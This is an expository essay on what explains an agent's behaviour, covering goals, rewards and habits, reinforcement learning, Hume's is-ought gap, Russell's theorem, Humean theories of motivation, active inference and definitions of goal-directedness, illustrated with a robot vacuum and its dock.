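# Goals, rewards and habits: what explains an agent's behaviour, and whether motivation can begin without a goal

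## Three ways to explain why an agent acts

In the broad sense common to philosophy, psychology and computer science, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. People, animals, robots and some computer programs all count. The usual way to explain what an agent does is to name its goal, the outcome that the action is for. One rival explanation is by reward: the agent values something and acts to get it. Another is by tendency alone, a disposition that evolution or learning has left behind and that aims at nothing. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about which of these is basic, and about whether any of them can account for motivation, the state that moves an agent to act for an outcome, in a system that started with no goal.

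The cognitive neuroscientist Amitai Shenhav asked experts on goal-directed behaviour in several fields how goals get selected, and they all said that nobody knows, according to Sensorimotor AI's *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* (2026), an account of one of his talks. Shenhav thinks laboratory tasks make this lack of knowledge hard to notice because the experimenter sets the goal and the reward, so researchers can model the task without explaining either.

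### One behaviour, three explanations

A robot vacuum cleaner with a low battery stops cleaning and drives to its charging dock. A hungry rat runs through a maze to the corner where it has found food before. A person gets up from a desk and walks to the kitchen. From the outside, the three look much alike, because each goes to a place where it can get food or power.

If a goal explains the robot's trip, charging is almost certainly an instrumental goal, one that an agent pursues only as a means to another. With the feature that iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum, calls "Recharge and Resume", the robot fills its battery and then drives back to where it stopped cleaning. A clean floor is the nearest thing the robot has to a final goal, which an agent pursues for its own sake. The person's walk involves more layers of goals. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives the example of the goal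 of not being hungry. One way to reach it is to cook, which requires ingredients, and the cook can collect them in any order. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe a similar series of goals in the *Introduction* to their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, where a man called Phil grasps a spoon so that he can eat his cereal, which he eats, ultimately, for nourishment.

Agents with different final goals can share instrumental ones. A robot that carries post has to charge its battery, and so does a robot with a different job. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued for a general version of this point in *The Superintelligent Will*. He also argued for the orthogonality thesis, that an agent at more or less any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. If the thesis is right, making a system more intelligent does not determine its final goal.

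Saying that the rat has a goal means more than saying that it tends to end up in a certain corner. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe two features of goals, though not as a strict definition. A goal steers behaviour towards whatever is likely to achieve it, and it combines with other goals and with new knowledge. For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps starts to stretch. Similarly, if the rat's goal is to eat and it learns that the food has moved, its route should change. Abel and Ho distinguish goals from desires, which may never affect behaviour, and from habits, which may not be rational.

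Reward offers another way to explain the rat's behaviour. It ran this way yesterday and found food, which is rewarding. That can mean two things. Perhaps the rat values the food, or the pleasure of eating it, and runs to get it. Or perhaps the food strengthened the running, so that the rat now runs more readily whatever it values. In that case reward explains how a tendency formed, and the rat may not be pursuing anything. Everyday talk of behaviour that "is about reward" doesn't distinguish between the two.

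Computer scientists have separate names for some of the parts. A reward signal is the number, or its biological counterpart, that a learning process uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. A reward function is the rule that assigns a reward to each situation, action or transition. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, uses about the simplest rule possible:

R_g(s) = 1 if s = g, and 0 otherwise,

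where s is the state of the environment and g is the goal state. Let g be the dock, and the robot earns 1 on the dock and 0 everywhere else. Put like that, goals and rewards look like one thing in two notations. Sutton's reward hypothesis is the claim that all goals can be well thought of in this way, as maximising expected cumulative reward.

It is less clear what the reward function would be in a person. At UMass Amherst's First Philosophy and Reinforcement Learning Symposium in May 2026, Paul de Font-Reaulx argued that biological reward signals, somewhat like sights and sounds, are evidence about a more basic value that the mind represents and tries to increase. On that view, a person who acts only for pleasure has mistaken evidence about value for the value itself.

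The third kind of explanation uses neither goals nor valued rewards, and it may be enough to explain the robot's behaviour. A European patent application describes docking as a series of steps. The robot detects that its battery is low, turns to line itself up with the overlap between two infrared beams from the base station, detects contact between the charging terminals, charges, and goes back to vacuuming. It can follow these steps without treating the dock as worth reaching.

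William Grey Walter, a British physiologist, built machines of this kind from 1949 onwards, wheeled robots that he called tortoises. Margaret Boden's *Grey Walter's Anticipatory Tortoises* lists their parts as two valves, two relays, two motors, two condensers and one sensor. A few rules linked the light level to the motors. In the dark, the drive motor ran at half speed and the steering motor at full speed, so the machine wandered. In moderate light, the drive motor ran at full speed and the steering motor stopped, so the tortoise headed towards the lamp. In strong light, the steering motor restarted at half speed and the tortoise turned away. Carnegie Mellon University's *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie* describes how one of them, Elsie, would dance near its lighted recharging hutch until its battery ran low and then go in. An onlooker would have called it hungry, and Boden lists goal seeking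 among the behaviours that emerged from these simple responses. A large part of the dispute is whether the word "goal" applies literally there.

Animals acquire tendencies too. A habit is a learned response that a situation triggers regardless of what the outcome is currently worth. For example, someone who habitually walks to the kitchen at eleven every morning goes even after a large breakfast. An evolved tendency exists because it helped ancestors reproduce, whether or not the animal has a goal. Selection requires only that some variants leave more copies than others, so nobody has to intend the result. The forum post *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* distinguishes "revealed" goals from internal ones. An observer can infer a revealed goal from whatever a thing propagates, so even a growing ice crystal has one. An internal goal is part of the agent's own model of the world.

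### The reinforcement-learning loop

Reinforcement learning, the study of how to learn by trial and error from reward, joins these parts in a loop. At each step the agent observes a state s and takes an action a. Its policy maps what it has observed to what it does, with π(a|s) as the probability of taking action a in state s. The environment then moves to a new state s′ and returns a reward r, a single number, and the learning process adjusts the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Since an action's reward can come many steps later, most methods also estimate the value V(s) of each state, which is the total reward to expect from there on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If the robot's run ends at the dock, where it earns 1, and γ is 0.9, then a spot one move away has a value of 0.9 and a spot two moves away 0.81, provided that the robot takes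 the shortest route. The robot can therefore reach the dock by always moving to the neighbouring spot with the highest value. It doesn't know these values at first and learns them from prediction errors, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), which measure how far the reward plus the discounted value of the new state differs from the old estimate. A positive error raises the estimate for the state that the robot has just left, and a negative one lowers it.

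Sutton and Barto point out that the policy alone is enough to determine behaviour. An engineer could therefore train the robot and switch off the reward signal, and the robot would keep docking. An agent also doesn't have to learn during its lifetime. In what Sutton and Barto call evolutionary methods, the engineer runs many fixed policies, each in its own copy of the environment, keeps those that collect the most reward, adds random variations of them and repeats. This improves the population of policies without improving any individual one.

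In the standard framework, as Gershman observes, agents pursue goals given to them. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) examines where those goals come from. In artificial intelligence, the engineer supplies them by writing the reward function. Biological theories start from internal set points, such as a body temperature that an animal has to maintain, and attribute the origin of those set points to evolution, a process with no goals of its own.

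### The dilemma

That regress suggests an argument, which runs as follows.

1. Whatever an agent does serves a goal built into it or a reward it values, or else expresses a tendency that aims at nothing.
2. A goal, or the valuing of a reward, already presupposes that something matters to the agent.
3. A tendency that aims at nothing is not motivation.
4. So nothing yields motivation from a goal-free start.

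Premise 1 depends on the classification, which must cover even behaviour that serves no purpose. The forum post *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* gives three examples: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A", and an agent that acts at random. All three fit easily under tendencies. Separating the categories from one another is harder. To distinguish goals from habits, psychologists use outcome devaluation, a test that makes an outcome unwanted after training and checks whether the action that produced it declines. Whether goals are distinct from rewards is a mathematical question, because the distinction disappears if every goal can be written as a reward to maximise.

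Premise 2 is nearly true by definition for goals. It applies to rewards only if the agent values them, but the loop does not require that, only a signal that changes the policy. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, another forum post, repeats a slogan from the AI safety debate, "Utility ≠ Reward", meaning that the goal a system picks up in training might or might not match its reward function. Asking whether people, animals and trained AI systems act for the sake of reward is therefore a way to test this premise. If reward shapes behaviour but the agent does not value the reward, the behaviour falls under premise 3 instead.

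Habits and evolved tendencies test premise 3. The lecture *Goal-Directed and Habitual Processes*, in the series Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, contains an argument against the premise. A habit links a stimulus to an action, and the link grew strong because rewarding outcomes often followed the action. The argument is that habitual processes exist to let the agent bring about such outcomes repeatedly, so the action occurs in order to bring them about and is therefore directed at an outcome. A defender of the premise will object to the step from "exist to" to "directed at". A heart exists to pump blood, but it does not follow that the heart, or its owner, is aiming at anything when it beats.

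Premises 1 to 3 classify the states an agent can be in but don't cover how it moves from one to another, so 4 doesn't follow from them alone. A defender has to add that whatever matters to an agent later must have mattered to it, in some form, at the start. Research on how evolution, development and training produce agents with goals is relevant to this added premise, as is an online dispute over whether a reasoner that does not know its goal could arrive at one by reasoning.

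### What "yields" and "goal-free" can mean

Suppose nothing matters to a system, and it has one true belief, that there is a charging dock three metres to the left. We can ask three questions about it. The first, about logical inference, is whether it follows from the belief that the system ought to go to the dock. By David Hume's is-ought gap, the claim that no "ought" follows from facts alone, it does not. The second, about psychological motivation, is whether the belief would move the system to go. This is a separate question because an agent might accept that it ought to go and still stay where it is. The third, about causal origin, is whether a process that wants nothing, such as selection among many such systems, could turn the system or its descendants into seekers of docks. The answer to this one doesn't depend on whether anyone reasoned well or badly along the way.

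"Yields" in line 4 can carry any of these senses, and rejecting one does not settle the others. An April 2026 forum post, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, illustrates the difference. It grants that pure reason cannot compel a mind that starts from zero assumptions, then defends the causal claim that among agents which arise, persist and compete in rich environments, selection favours goals that are pursued through intelligence and keep options open. In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, the philosopher David Spurrett also makes a causal claim. He argues that states which represent the world will not bring an evolved creature a net benefit unless something else sets priorities among the things it can do. Neither claim would help a reasoner derive an "ought".

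"Goal-free" is also ambiguous, and Gershman's rule R_g helps to separate its meanings. It can mean that no goal exists, because the system could hold one but nobody has set g, as with a new vacuum that has not been given a job. It can also mean that g exists but the system cannot read it. The forum post *Alignment is not intelligent* centres on a similar case, an intelligence that has no preference now, expects that it may have one later, and prepares for as many possible preferences as it can. In a third sense, the system ranks all outcomes equal, because its reward function is complete but returns the same number everywhere. If that number is 0 and the value estimates start at 0, every prediction error is 0 + γ·0 − 0 = 0, and the loop can run forever without favouring one action over another.

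Finally, the system may have no mechanism for ranking outcomes. The twitching robot has no R or g and no place to put them, yet it moves. An engineer could give the indifferent system a goal by changing one number in its reward function, but the twitching robot would need new parts. A starting point is goal-free in the strict sense if no outcome counts as better than another for the system. The blank, indifferent and unequipped systems all meet that condition. A system with an unknown goal does not, because some outcomes are already better than others for it and it only has to find out which.

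## From facts to oughts, and from belief to motivation

The Scottish philosopher David Hume defended both the is-ought gap and the claim that a belief about the facts can't motivate anyone by itself. He made the two claims in different parts of *A Treatise of Human Nature*, published in 1739 and 1740.

Hume's claim about "ought" concerns inference. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, he remarks that writers on morality start with statements about God or human affairs, all of which use "is" or "is not", and then switch without notice to "ought" and "ought not". He asks how the relation that "ought" expresses can be deduced from others entirely different from it.

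The claim about belief concerns what makes people act. Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, argues that reason alone can never be a motive. Reasoning can show that one thing causes another, but if we are indifferent to both, the connection can't matter to us either. His example is a merchant who adds up his accounts with someone because he wants to know what sum will pay his debt. A merchant who didn't care about the debt could get the same total and pay nothing. Similarly, the system to which nothing matters can believe there is a dock three metres to the left and have no motive to act on that belief.

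Readers tend to confuse the two claims, partly because Hume used the one about motivation as a premise in his moral philosophy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume* calls this the "Influence Argument": moral distinctions can influence what people do, reason alone cannot, and so moral distinctions are not the product of reason alone. The argument appears in the same section of the *Treatise* as the remark about "ought", but the remark doesn't depend on it. The philosopher J. L. Mackie called the remark "plainly an afterthought", and Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, agrees that it is largely independent of what Hume says about the passions. The rationalist Ralph Cudworth had made the same point about inference before Hume, and Thomas Reid, who disagreed with Hume about much else, readily accepted it. One can therefore consistently hold that no "ought"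 follows from facts but reason can still move people, or that facts do entail duties but knowing one's duty can fail to motivate.

### The missing premise

Pigden explains that the argument from "God commands that I do X" to "I ought to do X" is not valid as it stands. Adding the premise "If God commands that I do X, then I ought to do X" makes it valid, but that premise is itself a moral principle.

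The same thing happens with the dock. A programmer might offer the rule "if the battery is low, go to the dock" to get from the fact to the action. If the rule describes how the machine works, it implies only that the machine will go. If it is an instruction, or a claim about what the machine ought to do, it implies an "ought" only because it already contains one. Mentioning a desire doesn't help, because "the system wants to charge" and "docking is the only way to charge" are both statements of fact. To conclude that the system ought to dock, we would have to add that it ought to take the means to what it wants.

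This reasoning relies on the old idea that a valid argument never yields anything that wasn't already in its premises. That is true of syllogisms, whose conclusions contain only terms that appear in the premises, and Pigden thinks Hume probably had syllogisms in mind. The idea fails in modern logic, where contradictory premises entail every sentence, and any sentence A entails "A or B", whatever B is about.

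### Prior's dilemma

The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior had defended the is-ought gap in a book of 1949. In a 1960 paper, "The Autonomy of Ethics", he used "A or B" to attack it. Pigden gives a slightly simplified version of his example, which begins with a fact:

- Tea is a common drink in England.
- Therefore, either tea is a common drink in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot.

This is valid, because an "either-or" sentence is true whenever one of its halves is. The next argument uses the same either-or sentence as a premise:

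- Tea is not a common drink in England.
- Either tea is a common drink in England or every New Zealander ought to be shot.
- Therefore, every New Zealander ought to be shot.

This argument is also valid, even if its premises are false, because ruling out one half of the either-or sentence leaves the other. If the either-or sentence is an "ought" sentence, then the argument from tea-drinking in England has an "ought" conclusion and a purely factual premise. If it isn't, then the second argument has an "ought" conclusion and two premises, neither of which is an "ought" sentence. Either way, there is a counterexample to the gap between facts and oughts, provided that every sentence is either factual or an "ought" sentence and keeps its classification wherever it appears.

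One response is to treat mixed sentences separately and claim only that purely normative conclusions never follow from purely descriptive premises. Gratzl and Pavlović (2023), in *Is, Ought, and Cut*, prove this for a range of deontic logics (logics of obligation and permission), setting aside trivial cases. But the result doesn't cover bridge premises, because they are mixed sentences. It therefore doesn't settle whether the facts could yield "if the battery is low, the system ought to dock".

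Pigden instead lets the classification depend on the inference. He replaces the "ought" claim in Prior's argument with one about hedgehogs: tea-drinking is common in England, so either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. This argument is just as valid, but nobody would think we could learn anything about hedgehogs from it. In Pigden's sense, an expression is vacuous in the conclusion of a valid argument if we can replace it throughout the conclusion with any other expression of the same grammatical type and the argument stays valid. He proves that a non-logical expression can occur non-vacuously in the conclusion only if it also occurs in the premises. The "ought" that Prior derives from tea-drinking is vacuous. When the same either-or sentence is used as a premise, the conclusion depends on its "ought", so that argument doesn't start from facts alone.

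Pigden's proof doesn't cover logical words, so he has to deny that deontic logic, which treats "ought" as one, is really logic. The philosopher Gerhard Schurz accepts deontic logic and proves something similar within it. If the premises contain no "ought" and the conclusion does, we can replace whatever falls within the scope of the "ought" without making the argument invalid. *Barriers to Entailment* (Pigden 2025), a review of a book by the logician Gillian Russell, illustrates this with a conclusion that the New Zealanders ought to be praised, pampered and preserved instead. Schurz has to start from an agreed list of normative words, and the two sides often disagree about what belongs on it. His proof also applies only to logics with no built-in principles linking what is to what ought to be.

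### Russell's theorem

In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Russell asks whether a sentence could change from true to false if the norms changed and everything else stayed the same. This test doesn't require a list of normative words.

Each of her models has a set W of possible worlds, one of which is the actual world, and specifies which basic sentences are true at each world. Each model also has a non-empty set S of "superb" worlds. "It ought to be that φ" is true if φ holds at every world in S. An S-shift of a model keeps the worlds and the facts but may replace S with a different non-empty set of worlds. A sentence is normative if it is true in some model and false in some S-shift of that model. A set of premises is non-normative if no S-shift turns it from true to false.

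The theorem is this, with Γ for the premises, φ for the conclusion and "a model of" meaning a model that makes something true:

Non-normative premises Γ entail a normative conclusion φ only if every S-shift of every model of Γ is a model of φ.

To prove this, suppose that the exception does not apply. Then some model of Γ has an S-shift in which φ is false. Since Γ is non-normative, it is still true after the shift. We now have a model with true premises and a false conclusion, so Γ does not entail φ.

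The dock example can be modelled with two worlds. Both have a dock to the left, but the system goes to it in one and stays put in the other. If S contains only the world where it goes, it is true that the system ought to go. If S instead contains only the world where it stays, the "ought" is false, even though the dock is still to the left.

Prior's either-or sentence is normative on this definition because its truth depends on S in a model where tea-drinking is uncommon. The argument that begins with common tea-drinking falls under the exception, since no S-shift can make tea-drinking uncommon. The argument that uses the either-or sentence as a premise has a normative premise set. The bridge premise about the battery is also normative, because an S-shift can make it false in a model where the battery is low. Russell's earlier theorem with Greg Restall used a stricter definition, on which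 such conditionals were neither descriptive nor normative. She now thinks that version left out part of what Hume's Law should cover.

The exception allows for more than Prior's tricks. Many philosophers believe that "ought" implies "can", so if the system cannot reach the dock, it is not the case that it ought to. George Mavrodes pointed out in 1964 that this seems to go from a fact to a normative conclusion. Vranas (2010), in *Comments on Greg Restall & Gillian Russell's "Barriers to Implication"*, objected to the earlier theorem on the grounds that "A is necessary" entails "A is obligatory". Russell accepts that both inferences are valid in her logic. An action that occurs in no possible world is not obligatory on any choice of S, and one that occurs in every possible world is obligatory on every choice of S.

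Running the proof in reverse shows that every valid argument from non-normative premises to a normative conclusion meets the exception clause. The theorem therefore rules out none of these arguments, but it is useful because it shows that all their conclusions would hold whatever the norms were. Facts can rule out an obligation to do the impossible, but if the system could either go to the dock or stay, and the premises leave both open, they do not entail that it ought to go.

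### Carroll's Tortoise

Even if the system accepts that there is a dock nearby, and accepts the bridge premise that if there is a dock nearby it ought to go there, it might draw no conclusion and stay where it is.

Lewis Carroll described a reasoner like this in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", a dialogue published in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1895. The Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but it does not accept that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept a third premise, that if the first two are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts this as well and still doesn't draw the conclusion. Achilles now needs a fourth premise, that if the first three are true, the conclusion must be true, and so on without end.

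Achilles goes wrong by treating a rule of inference as one more thing to believe. At some point the reasoner has to draw the conclusion, and adding another premise doesn't do that. In "Practical Tortoise Raising" (1995), the philosopher Simon Blackburn applied the point to action. Someone who accepts "I ought to go" but doesn't move may still not move after also accepting "I ought to do what I ought to do". Likewise, a robot can have the text of a docking rule in its memory and never dock, because its processor stores the text as data and doesn't run it as a program.

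Carroll's dialogue shows that accepting propositions isn't enough for inference or action, but it leaves open what else an agent needs. It therefore doesn't prove the Humean theory of motivation, on which the missing ingredient is desire. The Tortoise lacks a disposition to draw conclusions, which isn't obviously a desire for anything. Grey Walter's mechanical tortoises had dispositions to move without accepting any premises.

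### Why Humeans think that desire is needed

Hume's own argument for desire was that a belief represents the world and can be false, while a passion is an "original existence" that represents nothing. On this view, being angry is no more a mistake than being thirsty or more than five feet tall. Hume concluded that reason can't contradict a passion, and even that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

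Hume did allow beliefs to influence desires in two ways. By reasoning, we can learn that a proper object of a passion exists, and we can work out how to get what we already want. For example, someone may long for a piece of fruit because it looks delicious, then stop longing for it when they learn that it tastes bad. The belief changes the desire only in someone who already prefers pleasant tastes to nasty ones.

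A critic can point to people who do their duty without feeling any desire to. Hume replies that some desires, such as benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children, are calm. They produce little emotion, so people mistake them for reason, and we know them more by their effects than by how they feel. Hume may well be right, but if acting is enough to prove that a calm desire was there, nothing could count as acting without one, and the theory becomes true by definition.

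Most modern Humeans also reject the idea that desires represent nothing, since a desire for tea is plainly about tea. Michael Smith's "The Humean Theory of Motivation" (1987) offered a better argument, based on an example of Elizabeth Anscombe's. A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopper's list doesn't match the basket, he should change what is in the basket, whereas the detective should correct a mismatch by changing his own list. Desires are like the shopper's list and beliefs are like the detective's, and philosophers call this difference direction of fit.

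Smith explains direction of fit by what each state tends to do. A belief that p tends to disappear when the person perceives that p is false. A desire that p tends to persist, and to dispose the person to make p true. His argument then has three premises:

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to desire.

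So anyone with a motivating reason has a desire.

The reason for premise 1 is that explaining an action by someone's reasons means saying what they were trying to achieve. Premise 2 is plausible because discovering that we haven't reached a goal doesn't usually make us drop it. When the robot's sensors show that it isn't on the dock, whatever is steering it there keeps doing so. Premise 3 is true only if "desire" covers every state of this kind, including a sense of duty and a cool determination to keep a promise. Smith accepts that. This broad definition makes the conclusion easier to defend but less exciting than it sounds, because a rationalist can agree that a person acting from duty has a "desire" in this sense.

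David Sobel and David Copp objected to the definition in 2001 because some people cling to beliefs against the evidence, and some desires fade once it's clear they won't come true. One could say instead that a belief *ought* to give way to contrary evidence, but then the definition of a psychological state contains an "ought". If the definition mentions only tendencies, a thermostat may have a desire too, since its setting persists in a cold room and switches on the heating. So Smith's argument alone can't show that the robot is motivated in the way a person is.

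### Desires that come from beliefs

According to the Humean theory, a desire is present whenever a belief moves someone, and the belief did not produce that desire by itself. Smith's argument supports only the first claim. The second, which concerns where the desire came from, matters more for a system that starts with no goal.

Thomas Nagel attacked the part about origin in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). Some desires, such as hunger, simply come over us. Others are motivated, meaning we have them for reasons. Someone who is hungry and finds the fridge empty wants to go shopping because of both. Nagel agreed that whoever acts intentionally has a desire to do so. But he argued that if a consideration has motivated someone, the desire may simply follow from that fact and explain nothing further. He thought prudence was an example. People take precautions now for needs they will have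 only later, and in his view recognising the future reason can be enough to motivate them.

A Humean will answer that the desire to shop came from hunger, and that prudent people have a standing concern for their own future. On this view, whenever reasoning produces a new desire, it started from an older one. R. Jay Wallace called this "desire-out, desire-in" in 1990. The answer is convincing for shopping. For prudence, Nagel can ask what evidence there is for the standing concern apart from the prudent behaviour it is supposed to explain, a familiar problem with calm desires.

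John McDowell went further in "Are Moral Requirements Hypothetical Imperatives?" (1978). A kind person who notices that somebody is shy and sensitive may take care not to embarrass them. McDowell held that how the kind person sees the situation can fully explain the action, and that we ascribe the desire afterwards, because the person acted. He expected the objection that someone else could know the same facts and not care, and replied that an unmoved person doesn't see the situation in quite the same way.

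Humeans answer with cases of depression. Michael Stocker described in 1979 how people can lose all will to help others while still believing that helping would be good, and Smith later used such cases. If the belief can remain when the motivation is gone, they seem to be separate states. McDowell can reply that depression clouds the person's view of the situation. The dispute then depends on whether we can tell that two people see a situation alike without checking whether it moves them both. If we can't, no case could count against McDowell, and his position is as hard to test as Hume's appeal to calm passions.

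Smith later took a middle position in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He thinks that believing one would want to do something if fully rational can lead to a new desire to do it, because rational people tend towards coherence between such beliefs and their desires. On this view, reasoning can create desires that don't derive from older ones, but only in thinkers who tend towards coherence. Carroll's Tortoise shows that a thinker can lack a tendency of that kind. Constitutivists, who think that being an agent commits one to certain aims, would say that no real agent could lack the tendency towards coherence.

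None of these critics gives a reason to expect that learning where the dock is will motivate the indifferent system. Nagel starts from people who recognise reasons, and McDowell's kind person sees things as she does because of her upbringing. Even if the critics are right that belief can motivate without a separate desire, the beliefs they discuss are about what is worth doing, and other things have already shaped the people who hold them.

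### Predictions instead of desires

Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed, appears to explain behaviour without desires. It holds that the brain predicts its sensory input and acts to make those predictions come true.

The agent has a model of how hidden states of the world, s, produce its observations, o. It also has a current belief about those states, q(s). Free energy, the quantity that it minimises, is

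F = D[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)] − ln p(o).

The term D is never negative and measures how far the current belief is from the best belief that the model allows after the observation. The term −ln p(o) is surprise, which is large when the model gave the observation a low probability. Perception reduces D by revising the belief. Action can reduce surprise by changing what the agent observes. According to the theory, when someone raises an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm. The prediction is false at first, but the brain gives less weight to the sensory signals that the arm has not moved, and reflexes move the arm until the prediction is true.

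Planning requires the agent to compare possible courses of action by the observations that they would lead to. A common formula for the expected free energy of a plan π is

G(π) = −(expected information gain) − E[ln p(o|C)],

where E is the average over the observations expected under the plan and p(o|C) is the "prior preference", a probability distribution over observations. The agent favours plans with low G, so it seeks out information and observations that it "expects" in the sense of p(o|C). Suppose that a robot's prior preference gives "on the dock" a probability of 0.9 and "off the dock" 0.1, and that it has nothing to learn from either. A plan that is certain to end on the dock costs −ln 0.9, about 0.11. One that is certain to end elsewhere costs −ln 0.1, about 2.30. The robot goes to the dock, and nothing in the mathematics bears the name "desire".

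The best-known objection is the dark-room problem. If an agent wants to avoid surprise, why doesn't it find a dark, silent room and stay there? Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in "Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem" (2012) that surprise depends on the agent's model. People do not expect to sit in the dark and starve, so a dark room soon becomes very surprising to them. The information term also gives the agent a reason to leave, because there is little to learn in an empty room.

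This reply explains why people leave dark rooms, but it does so by giving them expectations that look very much like desires. For someone in a long famine, all the evidence indicates that she will go hungry tomorrow, and an ordinary prediction would adjust to it. If she is to keep searching for food, her "expectation" of being fed has to persist despite the evidence and drive her to make it true, which is how Smith defined a desire.

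The philosopher Colin Klein argued in "What Do Predictive Coders Want?" (2018) that attempts to solve the problem within predictive accounts of the brain either fit the evidence badly or require too much computation. He thought Friston's more general principle might avoid these objections, but only as a highly idealised model. In "Beliefs and Desires in the Predictive Brain" (2020), the psychologists Daniel Yon, Cecilia Heyes and Clare Press raised the related worry that a theory with only predictions blurs the difference between what an animal believes and what it wants. Clark defended the predictive approach in "Beyond Desire?" (2020), arguing that predictions can explain what desires do without a separate kind of state.

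The brain may well use one kind of signal for both jobs, as Clark claims, and that would be an important discovery. But it wouldn't show that an agent can do without desires, because the formula for G still separates them from beliefs. The robot's beliefs about where it is change with its observations, while in the usual models p(o|C) stays as the modeller set it. If the modeller gives both observations a probability of 0.5, each plan scores about 0.69 and the robot has no reason to prefer the dock. It may still explore if there is something to learn, since the formula also rewards information, but that preference is built into the theory. An agent with a flat p(o|C) and nothing to learn is as indifferent as the system whose reward function returns the same number everywhere.

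### What the gap leaves open

The is-ought gap is a limit on inference, but some people have concluded from it that moral claims can't be true or false. Pigden points out that Russell proves similar theorems for other subjects. Claims about the future don't follow from claims about the past, and general claims don't follow from particular ones, again with qualifications, yet nobody concludes that general claims can't be true. He adds that even if the moral facts depend necessarily on the other facts, the principle that connects them isn't a truth of logic, so the gap remains. *On the Triviality of Hume's Law* (2010) describes the gap as "meta-ethically inert" because it neither refutes naturalism (the view that moral truths require no special moral facts) nor supports the view that moral claims state no facts.

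The gap also doesn't explain how agents come to have goals. When an engineer gives the indifferent system a goal, neither the engineer nor the system has deduced an "ought" from anything. Hume believed that some of our desires are instincts "originally implanted in our natures", and we don't have to deduce an instinct to have it.

Hume's claim about motivation doesn't exclude such causes either. If belief needs desire in order to move an agent, a system without desires won't start to act for an outcome merely by learning more facts. But this leaves open whether damage, growth, training or natural selection could give it a desire. In the same section as his remark about "ought", Hume insists that we can discover what causes what only by experience. By his own standards, then, no argument from the meanings of "is" and "ought" could show that a process without goals can't produce an agent that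 has them.

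## What makes behaviour goal-directed

A thermostat's setting may count as a desire for warmth on Smith's definition, and many people would take this as a sign that the definition is too broad. Engineers, philosophers and psychologists have proposed other ways to decide whether behaviour is goal-directed. Four cases help to compare their proposals: the thermostat, a heat-seeking missile following an aeroplane, a ball rolling downhill, and a rat pressing a lever that delivers food.

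### Feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) gave the best-known engineering definition in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*. They called behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite relation in space or time to something else. They admitted that this was vague and used examples to clarify it. A clock is not purposeful, because its movement, though orderly, doesn't lead to a final condition. A gun can be used for a purpose, but someone can also fire it at random, so the purpose isn't in the gun. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism, by contrast, is purposeful in itself.

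The torpedo uses negative feedback, so the gap between its present state and the goal controls what it does next. If a thermostat is set to 20°C and the room is at 17°C, the heating runs until the three-degree error is gone. The missile steers to reduce the angle between its course and the heat of the aeroplane's engine. A rat walking to the lever also corrects its course on the way. The ball doesn't qualify, because Rosenblueth and colleagues counted behaviour as purposeful only if the object itself supplies the energy for it.

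An agent can have a goal and feedback and still fail, so failure doesn't show that it had no goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared a machine that overcorrects, swinging further off course each time, with a patient whose cerebellum is damaged. The patient wants to drink, but the hand holding the glass swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

The definition is harder to apply when the goal is absent. The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1959 that a cat may crouch in front of a mouse hole with no mouse in it. The cat receives no signals from a mouse, so it has no error to reduce, yet it is surely after a mouse. The natural explanation is that something inside the cat stands for the mouse. But Rosenblueth and his colleagues had deliberately left out what is inside an object and studied only its inputs and outputs.

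### Persistence and flexibility

William James suggested a different test in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly towards a magnet, and Romeo goes to Juliet. If we put a card between the filings and the magnet, the filings press against the card and stay there. If someone builds a wall between Romeo and Juliet, he climbs it or finds another way round.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel later gave a similar definition, in which goal-directed systems can reach the same end by different routes and keep returning to it when something pushes them off course. The ball is a problem for this definition too, because in a valley it rolls to the bottom from any side, and rolls back if we push it up the slope. Nagel answered that the disturbance and the correction have to be independent. Someone can open a window without the heating coming on, and the heating can come on with the window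 shut. Only the thermostat connects the two. But pushing the ball uphill itself creates the force that brings it back.

That rather technical condition excludes the ball but not the thermostat. Flexibility separates the thermostat from the rat, but only by degree, so this test gives no point on the scale at which goals begin. A thermostat has one switch and will keep using it even if the boiler is broken. A missile can turn in any direction but can do nothing else. A rat can press the lever with either paw, climb over an obstacle to reach it, or look for food elsewhere.

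### Prediction

According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), the philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in ascribing goals and other mental states to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. Dennett called this way of predicting the intentional stance, and contrasted it with predicting from physics or from how a thing was designed to work.

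One of his examples was the claim that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we knew that anyway. We can also already predict where the ball will go from gravity and the slope, and what the thermostat will do from its manual, without talking about desires. Assuming a goal is more useful to a pilot with a missile behind her plane. She may know nothing about its circuits, but if she assumes that it is after the hottest thing in the sky, she can predict that it will follow a flare.

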